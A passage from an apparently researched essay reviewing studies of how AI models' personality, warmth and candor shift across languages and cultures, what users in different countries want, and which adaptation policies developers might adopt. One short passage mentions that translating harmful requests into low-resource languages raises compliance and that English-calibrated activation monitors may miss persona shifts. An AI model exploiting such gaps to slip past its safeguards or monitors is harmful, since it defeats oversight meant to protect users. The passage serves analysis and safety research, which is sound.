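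For neuroticism in Spanish, however, changing the translation mattered about five times as much as changing from English to the published Spanish version. Scores on the published Spanish version were 0.32 points lower than on the English one, and scores on the machine translation were another 1.64 points lower. The scale has only six items, so a single answer that flips from yes to no moves the score by a full point.

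Amidei and colleagues conclude that language switching probably explains more than translation does, which is reasonable for extraversion in Portuguese and Slovak but not for every score. They call the differences between the published and machine translations minimal, but 10 of their 20 comparisons between the two were statistically significant, and the neuroticism gaps in Spanish and Hebrew were larger than most of the gaps between languages.

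The study may also understate the effect of language because only the items changed language. The instructions stayed in English because GPT-4o was then more likely to answer with just yes or no. A real user would normally write everything in one language.

### Language and national stereotypes

In another experiment, Amidei and colleagues kept the questionnaire in English and told GPT-4o to answer as a native speaker from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland or Australia. Translation could not affect these results, but the scores still varied a lot. Extraversion was 3.05 when no country was specified, and ranged from 4.75 for the United Kingdom to 5.97 for Australia. Neuroticism ranged from 1.05 for Australia to 3.70 for the United Kingdom.

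Extraversion rose for all five countries, so part of the rise probably has little to do with nationality. A model may give more sociable answers when portraying any person than when answering as an assistant. The differences between countries are better evidence of stereotypes. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-4o referred to community and harmony in Canada and to mood swings in the United Kingdom. A model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at an answer, but these explanations fit the scores.

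Models have also learned cultural differences that psychologists have measured. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 simulated Americans and South Koreans answering a questionnaire in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the known difference between the two countries on each of the Big Five. Its ratings were too high on average. They also varied less than people's, as one might expect if it was portraying a typical Korean each time.

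These experiments named a nationality in their prompts. An ordinary user writing in Chinese usually doesn't, so the language itself would have to suggest one. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of language alone in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using tasks psychologists developed to compare East Asian and Western thinking. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that Chinese prompts led to more relationship-focused and context-aware answers, and English prompts to more individualistic and analytical ones. The effects were medium to large. Lu and colleagues also found that the difference affected GPT's advice, making it more likely to recommend advertisements about relationships with others when they asked in Chinese.

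A later study, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), found a less consistent pattern when it compared GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 in Chinese and English. In one task, the models generated more objects in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9 on average), as research on East Asian attention to background would predict. But when they wrote descriptions, they mentioned more objects in English (10.9 against 10.1), contrary to that prediction.

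"Medium to large" effects in models may be harder to notice than they sound. In the same study, Chinese prompts led the models to explain events somewhat more in terms of groups, with an average score of 3.05 against 2.93 in English. The gap is only 0.12 points, but it counts as about a third of a standard deviation because the models' answers varied so little. The same gap would be a much smaller effect among people, whose answers vary more.

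A sharper test would vary the language while keeping the user's identity fixed. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) takes this approach. If *u* is a description of the user, *x* a question and *l* the language, a model *M* is inconsistent when

$$M(u, x, l_1) \neq M(u, x, l_2)$$

where the two answers differ in meaning and not just in words. Models were often inconsistent in this way, especially on everyday knowledge. A question in Spanish could bring up Spanish customs even for a user whose profile pointed to another country. This is good evidence that language can act as a cue to nationality, although the answers concerned facts and customs more than manner.

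Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a friend's message that hinted at mild depression. They wrote the scenario in Chinese or English and told the models to respond as someone in China or the United States would. Testing all four combinations can separate the effect of the language from that of an explicit nationality, and both influenced the responses.

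*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares telling a model in English to adopt a foreign persona with writing in that persona's language. It uses 600 questions about relationships in 12 languages and scores the advice on features such as tentativeness, emotional expression and positive tone. The two methods produced different advice, which suggests that language does more than call up a stereotype of its speakers. The differences mostly went in the same direction across models, but their size varied considerably. So a company that tests how its assistant treats Turkish users by writing "the user is Turkish" in an English prompt may get the wrong answer.

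Models also adopt the typical views of a language's speakers only to a limited extent. The magazine The Argument put questions from international values surveys to several models in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership than women, although many people in some of the countries where these languages are spoken would agree. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found a similar pattern in English and Chinese. GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between the two languages on two of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, including power distance for DeepSeek, but most other comparisons showed no significant difference.

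Perhaps developers train models more firmly on questions such as sexism than on how warmly to phrase advice. An assistant could then express the same opinion in Hindi and English but in different tones.

### English and Japanese dialogues

Researchers need to look at what assistants write to study their tone. For *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese with another AI agent. They used 54 combinations of three settings: a Big Five trait or none, a role (chat partner, salesperson or customer), and an emotional, rational or unspecified style. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 on the Big Five traits.

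The researchers compared the languages using the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. If *E* is the average English score in one of the *n* combinations and *J* is the Japanese one, then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (E - J)^2}{n}}$$

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, also rated the English dialogues. The disagreement between the two raters gives a rough idea of how large a difference between languages has to be before it is meaningful.

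| Trait | English and Japanese, same rater | Two raters, same English dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Neuroticism was the only trait whose scores clearly changed more with the language than with the rater. The comparison is imperfect because one rater may score everything higher than the other, which would affect the difference between raters but not the difference between languages scored by a single rater. Still, it supports Nagao and colleagues' conclusion that traits were broadly similar across languages.

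But RMSE can hide a few large differences. A gap of two points in only two of the 54 combinations would produce an RMSE of 0.38. In one of the largest gaps, Gemini rated GPT-5.2 much less emotionally stable in English than in Japanese when it chatted in an emotional style with no trait specified. The dialogues could really differ, or Gemini may score emotional language more harshly in English. Bilingual human raters could help determine which.

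Role and style often affected the assistant's apparent personality more than instructions to show a particular trait. In English chats, the choice between an emotional and a rational style explained about 45% of the variation in agreeableness, while an instruction to be highly agreeable explained about 10%. GPT-5.2 may already be so agreeable by default that the instruction changes little. An assistant's apparent personality could therefore differ between two countries because people there use it for different tasks, even if language has no effect.

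### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude's website. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*.

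Claude itself labeled which of 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, as psychologists do with trait words, and found four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigor. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed so that, for example, a larger share of personal questions in one language would not make Claude look warmer in that language.

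| Axis | Where Claude leaned most one way | Where it leaned the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth or rigor | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigor: English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humor and praise for users' ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good the plan is.

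English was at or near one end of three of the four axes. A developer who tests an assistant mainly in English could therefore misjudge how it usually behaves, and expect more criticism and warnings than many users of other languages receive.

The differences are averages and are a poor guide to any single conversation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes together account for only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. A single reply can also be both warm and rigorous. A position towards the warm end means warmth-related values were more prominent than rigor-related ones, and the reply may still have been accurate.

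The results did not come from a translated questionnaire, so a flawed scale cannot explain them, but labeling errors could explain part of them. Hindi speakers choose between several words for "you" that express different degrees of respect, and Claude may have labeled ordinary Hindi grammar as polite or warm. This explains the results for humor and praise less well. The adjustments for topic and task are also approximate, since two conversations about a new job can call for quite different advice.

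Anthropic doesn't know why the differences arise. It suggests that its training may instill consistent values better in languages with plentiful data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. The study cannot separate these explanations from the possibility that Claude is stereotyping users by nationality, because a person who writes in Hindi strongly hints at where they come from. Asking Claude for feedback on identical plans, in several languages and with the user's nationality stated, would separate them better.

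### Differences inside the model

Researchers can also look for a change of character in a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of relying on questionnaires or another model's judgment. Earlier research found a direction in these activations, the Assistant Axis, that separates a model's default assistant manner from states in which it plays another character. Researchers use such directions to monitor and steer models, but they had studied this one only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extends the work to other languages and finds that the assistant persona is not the same in all of them.

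A difference in activations matters for safety even if it is too small for users to notice. Models are more likely to comply with a harmful request when someone translates it into a language with little training data. A monitor calibrated on English conversations may not detect when an assistant departs from its usual character in another language.

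## What manner do users want, and what does a mismatch do?

Users disagree about how warm or human an assistant should be, often with people in their own country. An analysis of 1,500 people's wishes found few regional differences in requests about manner, but a smaller study found large ones between Chinese and American respondents. In one experiment, Japanese and American employees kept over 85% of the text of AI email drafts, whether or not the style matched their own. The experiment did not test whether a mismatch makes people trust an assistant less or misunderstand its advice.

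### Wishes in people's own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine telling an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits or features it should always show. Respondents had no list to choose from, so their answers show what came to mind first.

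One researcher read every answer and recorded whether the person wanted, rejected or had mixed feelings about each of roughly 50 values. The table shows some of the most common requests.

| Request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness, support and care | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Protection from harm | 21% |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% |
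| Careful judgment, including admitting uncertainty | 18% |
| Adapting to the user or the situation | 12% |
| A human-like manner | 9% |

Only truthfulness came close to half, and people meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views they thought an AI might suppress. An assistant that relied on expert consensus would seem truthful to the first group and evasive to the second.

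Assistants are already polite, and people may not think to ask for something they already get, so the low figures don't mean that most people are indifferent to politeness or friendliness. The answers are more useful for finding disagreements, because someone who bothers to reject a trait presumably dislikes it.

Among the common topics, respondents were most clearly divided over whether AI should have a human-like manner. About 15% mentioned it, of whom 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. Supporters asked for natural conversation, humor or emotional support. One conceded that AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few found human-like behavior creepy or worried that it might replace human relationships. A moderately human manner might satisfy neither group.

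Many people also described a default with exceptions. One wanted an AI that never sounds human unless someone asks it to, and others wanted different behavior in professional settings and in storytelling.

The study has less evidence on directness and deference than on warmth. Its categories came mostly from a general theory of human values and did not include directness, though some respondents asked for the truth even if it hurts. On deference, 18% of respondents objected to an AI that tries to influence people. Some of them wanted to make their own decisions, but others worried about political or commercial bias, which is a different concern.

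No one in the survey asked for an AI that returns favors, and only one person asked for respect for elders. Reciprocity matters enough in China to have its own scale in a personality inventory, so its absence from the answers could reflect who took the survey. People may also not expect a machine to return favors.

### Region, gender and education

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used regression to estimate how each characteristic of a respondent changed the chance of a request, holding the others constant. The table gives the main differences in percentage points. Each of the top five rows compares people from one region with people from elsewhere.

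| Group | Request | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | Careful judgment | +21.4 |
| Nordic countries | Adapting to the user or situation | +19.2 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13.3 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Adapting to the user or situation | +8.7 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Several viewpoints | −8.0 |
| Men | Friendliness, support and care | −12.5 |
| Men | Politeness | −5.6 |
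| People with graduate degrees | Careful judgment | +11.9 |
| People with graduate degrees | Truthfulness | +10.7 |
| People with graduate degrees | Friendliness, support and care | −8.8 |
| People with graduate degrees | Politeness | −11.2 |

The regional differences are about as large as those for gender and education, but most have little to do with warmth or politeness. No region differed significantly in how often people asked for politeness. For friendliness, the only significant regional difference was in a small group from an unspecified part of Asia, who asked for it 23 points less often. The margin of error runs from 2 to 44 points, so this result is a weak basis for any conclusion about Asian users.

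Gender and education predicted more consistently who asked for a warm or polite assistant, but still poorly. Most men and most women didn't mention friendliness. If the sample had equal numbers of each, a 12.5-point gap between them would mean that about 17% of men and 29% of women asked for it.

The clearest regional difference in manner was in whether people wanted a human-like assistant. But only 207 people in the whole survey clearly wanted or rejected one. Among them, those from Germanic Europe were 43 points less likely to want one, with a margin of error running from 6 to 80 points. The gap was 63 points when the researchers counted mixed feelings as rejection. Germanic Europeans may well be less keen on a human-like assistant, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

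The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and describe the regressions as exploratory. Their tables contain roughly 500 coefficients, and at the usual 5% threshold about 25 would look significant even if none of the characteristics mattered. The gender difference in friendliness is the least likely to be due to chance, since it is more than five times its standard error. The Germanic and Nordic differences in the table are nearly four times their standard errors. The estimates for Central and Eastern Europe and for sub-Saharan Africa are much less certain, and both fall just short of significance in the paper's appendix.

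The coding also adds uncertainty. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Friendliness was one of the categories they understood differently. Random coding errors would usually make groups look more alike than they are, so some real differences may be missing from the table.

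The larger problem is that the sample included only online workers who could answer in English. The researchers also acknowledge thin coverage of the Global South, with one African country, two South American countries and an unidentified Asian country. Japanese and Korean speakers, whose languages mark politeness in every sentence, might say more about politeness if surveyed in their own languages.

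### Chinese and American wishes

Researchers found larger cultural differences when they asked about particular qualities. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China.

Each person read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages a home, one that helps students learn or one that finds faults on an assembly line. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to have control over the system and to feel a connection with it.

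| Group | Importance of control | Importance of connection |
|---|---|---|
| European American | 4.21 | 2.61 |
| African American | 4.08 | 3.13 |
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 |

The gap between Chinese and European American respondents was more than one standard deviation for connection but only about half of one for control. Even the Chinese respondents generally considered control important, so the results don't suggest they would be happy for an AI to take over.

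The respondents also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The paper reports average scores. Each answer counted as 1 or 2, so the averages can be converted into the percentages below.

| Preferred AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
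| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

In the fifth row, nearly nine in ten Chinese respondents preferred an AI that behaves differently across situations, which seems to conflict with the idea of a consistent trait profile. However, the question doesn't distinguish between wanting an AI whose character varies and just wanting one flexible enough to do different jobs well.

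Ge and colleagues attribute the differences to how people see themselves. In their account, European American culture encourages people to see themselves as separate from and in charge of their surroundings, while Chinese culture encourages people to see themselves as connected to and influenced by their surroundings. A person with the second view might find it more natural for an AI to take part in social life. The ratings of control and connection accounted for some but not all of the difference in the other preferences.

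Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The Chinese respondents were younger, more often male and higher on their country's income scale, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors and for familiarity with AI. However, all nine pairs contrasted a more active AI with a less active one, so general enthusiasm for AI could have produced higher scores on every row. Respondents also chose between two descriptions, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

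These results are compatible with PRISM's. Few people may volunteer an opinion about whether an AI should have feelings, but most can choose an answer when asked. Ge and colleagues also surveyed Chinese people in Chinese, while PRISM included few comparable participants. Neither study shows what people want from a chatbot they use every day, because PRISM recorded general wishes and Ge and colleagues asked about imagined systems, none of which was specifically a chatbot. Someone might like the idea of an AI with feelings but get tired of one that talks about them.

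People in the same country can want different things from AI. African American respondents valued connection more than European Americans did and were more likely to want an AI with feelings. A developer who made an assistant more reserved for "American users" would be following European Americans' preferences more than African Americans'.

### What people mean by a shared wish

Surveys with short answers can miss differences in what people mean. For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) instead held discussions of up to six hours with laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024.

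According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, participants in Nigeria, Japan and Germany wanted AI to be accessible but interpreted the word differently. When they discussed education, Nigerian participants took it to mean good-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization. A simple division between East and West would not predict this agreement between Japanese and German participants. The discussions were more about AI's role in society than its manner, but people who ask for a "warm" or "respectful" assistant could also mean different things by those words.

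Users in many countries seem to want accuracy. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey of people from countries including Cameroon, France, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea. Respondents saw inaccurate information as the main threat to how AI represents their cultures, and about half were ambivalent about its ability to represent them at all.

### Email drafts in the wrong style

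Surveys record what people say they want, but people may behave differently when an AI tool offers them finished text. Sakai and colleagues tested this with 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees. The experiment was about text an AI writes on someone's behalf, so it is only indirect evidence of how people want an assistant to speak to them.

Each participant wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one asking for last-minute leave to attend a friend's wedding, one disagreeing with a plan, and one turning down a new project. They wrote the first email without help. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, which they could edit or ignore. One draft was low-context, with the message stated plainly, and the other was high-context, with more apologies, hedges and polite phrases. The order of the drafts and situations varied between participants.

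A bilingual coder then counted high-context markers, such as "I sincerely apologize" or "would it be possible to", in English translations of the Japanese emails and in the American originals. The table shows the average change in markers per 100 words, relative to the email people wrote without AI.

| Group | With the low-context draft | With the high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |
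| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |

Drafts that matched the usual style of the participant's country hardly changed how people wrote, while mismatched drafts changed it a lot. Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive. That describes the result, but the numbers don't show that a mismatch has any special influence on people.

The reason is how much of the drafts people kept. On average, text from the draft made up between 87% and 95% of the final email. Suppose someone keeps a share *r* of the draft and writes the rest in their own style. If *D* is the draft's marker score and *B* is the score of the email they wrote alone, then

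$$\text{change} \approx r\,(D - B)$$

With *r* at about 0.9, the email moves nearly all the way from the person's own style to the draft's. A draft far from that person's style will therefore shift the email more than a draft close to it, even if the person treats both the same way.

Dividing each change by the share of text people kept gives a rough estimate of how far each draft was from each group's own style. The high-context draft was about 5.2 markers above the American style but about 0.3 above the Japanese style. The low-context draft was about 4.3 markers below the Japanese style and 0.6 below the American one. Each draft was close to what one group would have written, which explains nearly all of the pattern in the table.

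If people had noticed a mismatch and objected to it, they would presumably have rewritten more of the draft. Japanese participants rewrote only slightly more when the draft was mismatched. Draft text made up 87% of their emails, compared with 90% when the draft matched. For American participants, the figures were 94% and 95%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The relationship between people's unaided and final emails also supports this reading. Among people who got the same kind of draft, the change in markers from the unaided email to the final one was 0.93 lower for each additional marker in the unaided email. Someone whose unaided email had five more markers than a colleague's would therefore finish with only about a third of a marker more. Some of this convergence is noise, since one email about a different situation is an imperfect measure of a person's style. Even so, the drafts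 seem to have erased most of the differences between individuals, including those between people from the same country.

### How typical were the drafts?

The changes were probably larger than ordinary office drafts would cause, because Sakai and colleagues selected drafts that differed sharply. They had three models write drafts for nine situations from English and Japanese prompts. For each of the three types of email, they chose the situation whose drafts differed most and used the drafts with the highest and lowest scores. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists.

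The scores for all 54 drafts give a better idea of what users might normally see. Each figure is the average number of high-context markers per 100 words across nine drafts.

| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

Every model wrote more high-context drafts when the prompt was in Japanese. The average gap between the languages was 2.7 markers, compared with 4.7 between the emails participants wrote with the two selected drafts. All the low-context drafts in the experiment came from English prompts, and all the high-context ones came from Japanese prompts. A Japanese employee who prompts in Japanese would therefore be more likely to get a draft like the matched one.

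The choice of model mattered too. GPT-5.5's drafts from Japanese prompts had fewer high-context markers than Claude's from English prompts. Two colleagues in the same Tokyo office could get noticeably different styles if they use different products.

The experiment also left out people who didn't generate both drafts. Of the Japanese participants, 96.6% generated both, compared with only 64.0% of the Americans. Some who never used the button said they wanted the email to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The American results therefore describe people who were fairly willing to use AI, and in real life many others would avoid a mismatch by writing the email themselves.

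### Which draft did people prefer?

After the last email, Sakai and colleagues asked which draft had felt more natural or appropriate. The answers are the study's most direct evidence of what people wanted.

| Group | Matched draft | Mismatched draft | Both equally | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 30% | 22% | 40% | 5% |
| Japanese | 49% | 19% | 23% | 9% |

Japanese participants clearly preferred the matched draft, 42 to 16. Among Americans the count was 27 to 20, which could easily be chance. Sakai and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because being too blunt with a boss is a bigger risk in Japan than being too apologetic is in the United States. But each person saw the two drafts in different situations, so some may have judged the content instead of the style.

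About a fifth of each group preferred the draft in the other country's typical style. An email tool that chose a style by nationality alone would presumably give these people the style they liked less.

The marker count is also a crude measure of style. "I hope this email finds you well" counts as high-context, although it is a routine opening in American emails and appeared in one of the low-context drafts. Removing several such phrases might not make an email seem any less polite to its recipient.

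### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

A complete draft makes it easy to accept someone else's style, but shorter suggestions can also affect how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested autocomplete with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote in English about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

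They asked the model for short, relevant text and did not mention any culture, whereas Sakai and colleagues chose their suggestions for contrast. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a festival.

The researchers measured how similar the texts were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, so part of the change was a general loss of variety.

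Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian and American writers who had AI suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. The suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. Both effects are small, but the effect on Indian writing is nearly twice as large.

The leave request is the most relevant task because it depends most on manner and least on local food or festivals. A simple computer model could tell whether the writer was Indian or American with 82.9% accuracy when the emails were written unaided. With AI suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 118 emails, but the drop was statistically significant. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, because the suggestions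 reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

Indian writers also relied on the tool more, with suggestions supplying 53% of their text on average, compared with 42% for Americans. As in the email experiment, how much text people accepted probably explains some of the difference in how far their writing shifted. The Indian writers changed at least one suggestion in slightly more tasks (63.5% vs. 59.4%), so the suggestions may have suited them a little less well.

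Losing a national style doesn't always hurt the writer. Someone in Bengaluru writing to a manager in Chicago may want to sound American. Both groups in the study also finished faster with the tool. But the writers in the study did not ask for a change of style, and the study didn't measure whether they noticed it or liked the result.

### Effects on trust and understanding

Neither writing experiment included a recipient. Sakai and colleagues asked participants to imagine sending their emails, but no boss read them. A Japanese manager might find the plainer request for wedding leave rude, or might appreciate its brevity. The manager might also suspect that an AI wrote it and not blame the employee for the tone. These reactions would affect the employee differently, and we can't predict from a count of apologies which is most likely.

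An assistant's manner can also affect whether people understand its advice. A user who is used to gentle criticism may take a blunt correction as an insult and ignore it, while a user who expects bluntness may miss a gentle one. Missing gentle criticism may be common everywhere, since the softened evaluation described earlier misled business students in China and South Korea about as much as Americans. Matching the user's usual style might therefore make an assistant more pleasant without making it easier to understand.

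Greater trust isn't necessarily good either, because people can trust a wrong answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 conversations in which PRISM participants compared replies from different models. They found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but it shows that people who value truthfulness can still choose or trust the wrong reply.

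A useful experiment would give people in several countries the same business plan with a serious flaw. An assistant would point out the flaw in each person's own language, bluntly to half of them and gently to the rest. The researchers would then ask people how much they liked and trusted the assistant, what was wrong with the plan, and whether they would still invest in it. If people in one country preferred the gentle version but missed the flaw more often when they received it, giving them the manner they preferred would leave them worse advised.

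## Should one trait profile serve every user?

An assistant can reasonably change its manner from user to user, but it should be as accurate and as willing to point out serious mistakes with one user as with another. Deciding what should trigger a change of manner is hard because nationality and language are weak guides to what an individual wants. Researchers have mostly tested cultural adaptation without asking users whether it helps them.

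### Four policies

A nurse who grew up in Seoul and works in Toronto might write to an assistant in English. A developer could use any of four policies to decide how the assistant should correct her.

The simplest option is one profile for everyone, so that the nurse gets the same manner as a user in São Paulo or Leeds. This is predictable and, in one sense, fair, because two people who submit the same work get the same criticism. A moral argument from Amanda Askell, who led the writing of Claude's constitution, partly supports it. She said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that "there is a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", and that people dislike manipulation and like being respected. But people who all want respect can still disagree about which remarks are respectful, so her argument supports shared standards better than a shared manner.

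A developer could instead set defaults by language or country. The case for this is strongest at the first message, when the assistant knows almost nothing else about the user. In Korean or Japanese, it must choose a level of politeness to finish a sentence, so it needs some default.

With individual adaptation, the assistant would follow the nurse's own wishes, which she might state outright or reveal over many conversations. People in the same country often want different things, as the PRISM answers showed. The assistant can also adjust as one person's needs change. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a short recommendation when a decision is urgent but a detailed explanation when exploring a new subject.

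The remaining policy is to fix certain commitments of the assistant and let its manner vary. The assistant would always tell the nurse about a dangerous error in her notes, but it could do so bluntly or with an apology. Users would then get the information they need in a form they can accept. A developer can combine this policy with country defaults or individual adaptation, because it only limits what those may change.

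### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

Both companies' documents come closest to fixed commitments with an adaptable manner, but Anthropic fixes more of the assistant's character.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI describes this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations and memories to judge what someone prefers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes a new principle on helping users understand and decide for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

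The Spec also limits how far a model should act on its guesses about what a user wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant would presumably make the second mistake if it withheld a criticism because it guessed that a Korean user would rather not hear it.

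An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, included a rule that customization, personalization and localization should never override principles above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override.

OpenAI's current policy therefore combines fixed commitments with a good deal of adaptation to individual users. Under the revised Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms by default, which could justify some adjustment by country.

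Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on a stable character. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will be very helpful, but also honest, thoughtful and concerned for the world. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, but its values and personality should stay the same. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions will find Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". A culturally savvy person behaves differently at a funeral in Lagos than at a meeting in Oslo, but still has the same recognizable character.

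Askell also told Axios that Claude can show care for someone by saying things that are hard to hear, without being "harsh and mean". This is a sensible aim, but people disagree about what is harsh, so Anthropic would still have to find out how a given correction sounds to different users.

### How much could adaptation help?

An invented example shows how much each policy could gain. Suppose directness runs from 0, for an assistant that only hints at criticism, to 1, for one that states all of it openly. The 60% of users who live in country A want 0.8 on average, and the 40% who live in country B want 0.3. Within each country, these preferences have a variance of 0.0625, or a standard deviation of 0.25.

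A simple way to score a policy is to take the gap between the directness each user wants and the directness they get, square it, and average the result. For users in one country who all get the same default,

$$\text{expected squared error} = (\text{default} - \text{average wish})^2 + \text{variance of wishes}$$

The best single profile is the average of what all users want, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The table compares it with three alternatives.

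| Policy | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile at 0.6 | 0.1025 | 0.1525 | 0.1225 |
| One profile at 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.1625 |
| A default for each country | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Perfect individual adaptation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Country defaults cut the average error by about half. The remaining 0.0625 comes from differences between people in the same country, and only adapting to individuals could remove it. If a developer in country A tuned the assistant to please people at home (the row for 0.8), users in B would have five times the error of users in A.

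Country defaults help this much only because the two averages are two standard deviations apart. In the workplace experiment with European American and East Asian students, the gap in indirectness was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. With that gap, a single profile would have an error of about 0.069, and country defaults would reduce it by only about 10%.

Individual adaptation would reach zero only if the assistant knew exactly what each person wanted. In practice it would have to learn from clues, such as a request to "just tell me what's wrong". Suppose each clue is an independent estimate of the user's wish with an error variance of 0.0625. If *v* is the error before any clues and *n* is the number of clues, the best weighted average of the starting point and the clues has an expected error of

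$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{v} + \frac{n}{0.0625}}$$

| Clues | Starting from one profile | Starting from a country default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The country default helps a lot in the first exchange but hardly at all after four good clues about the user. An assistant that remembers what users tell it therefore has much less need to know where they come from.

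### What squared error leaves out

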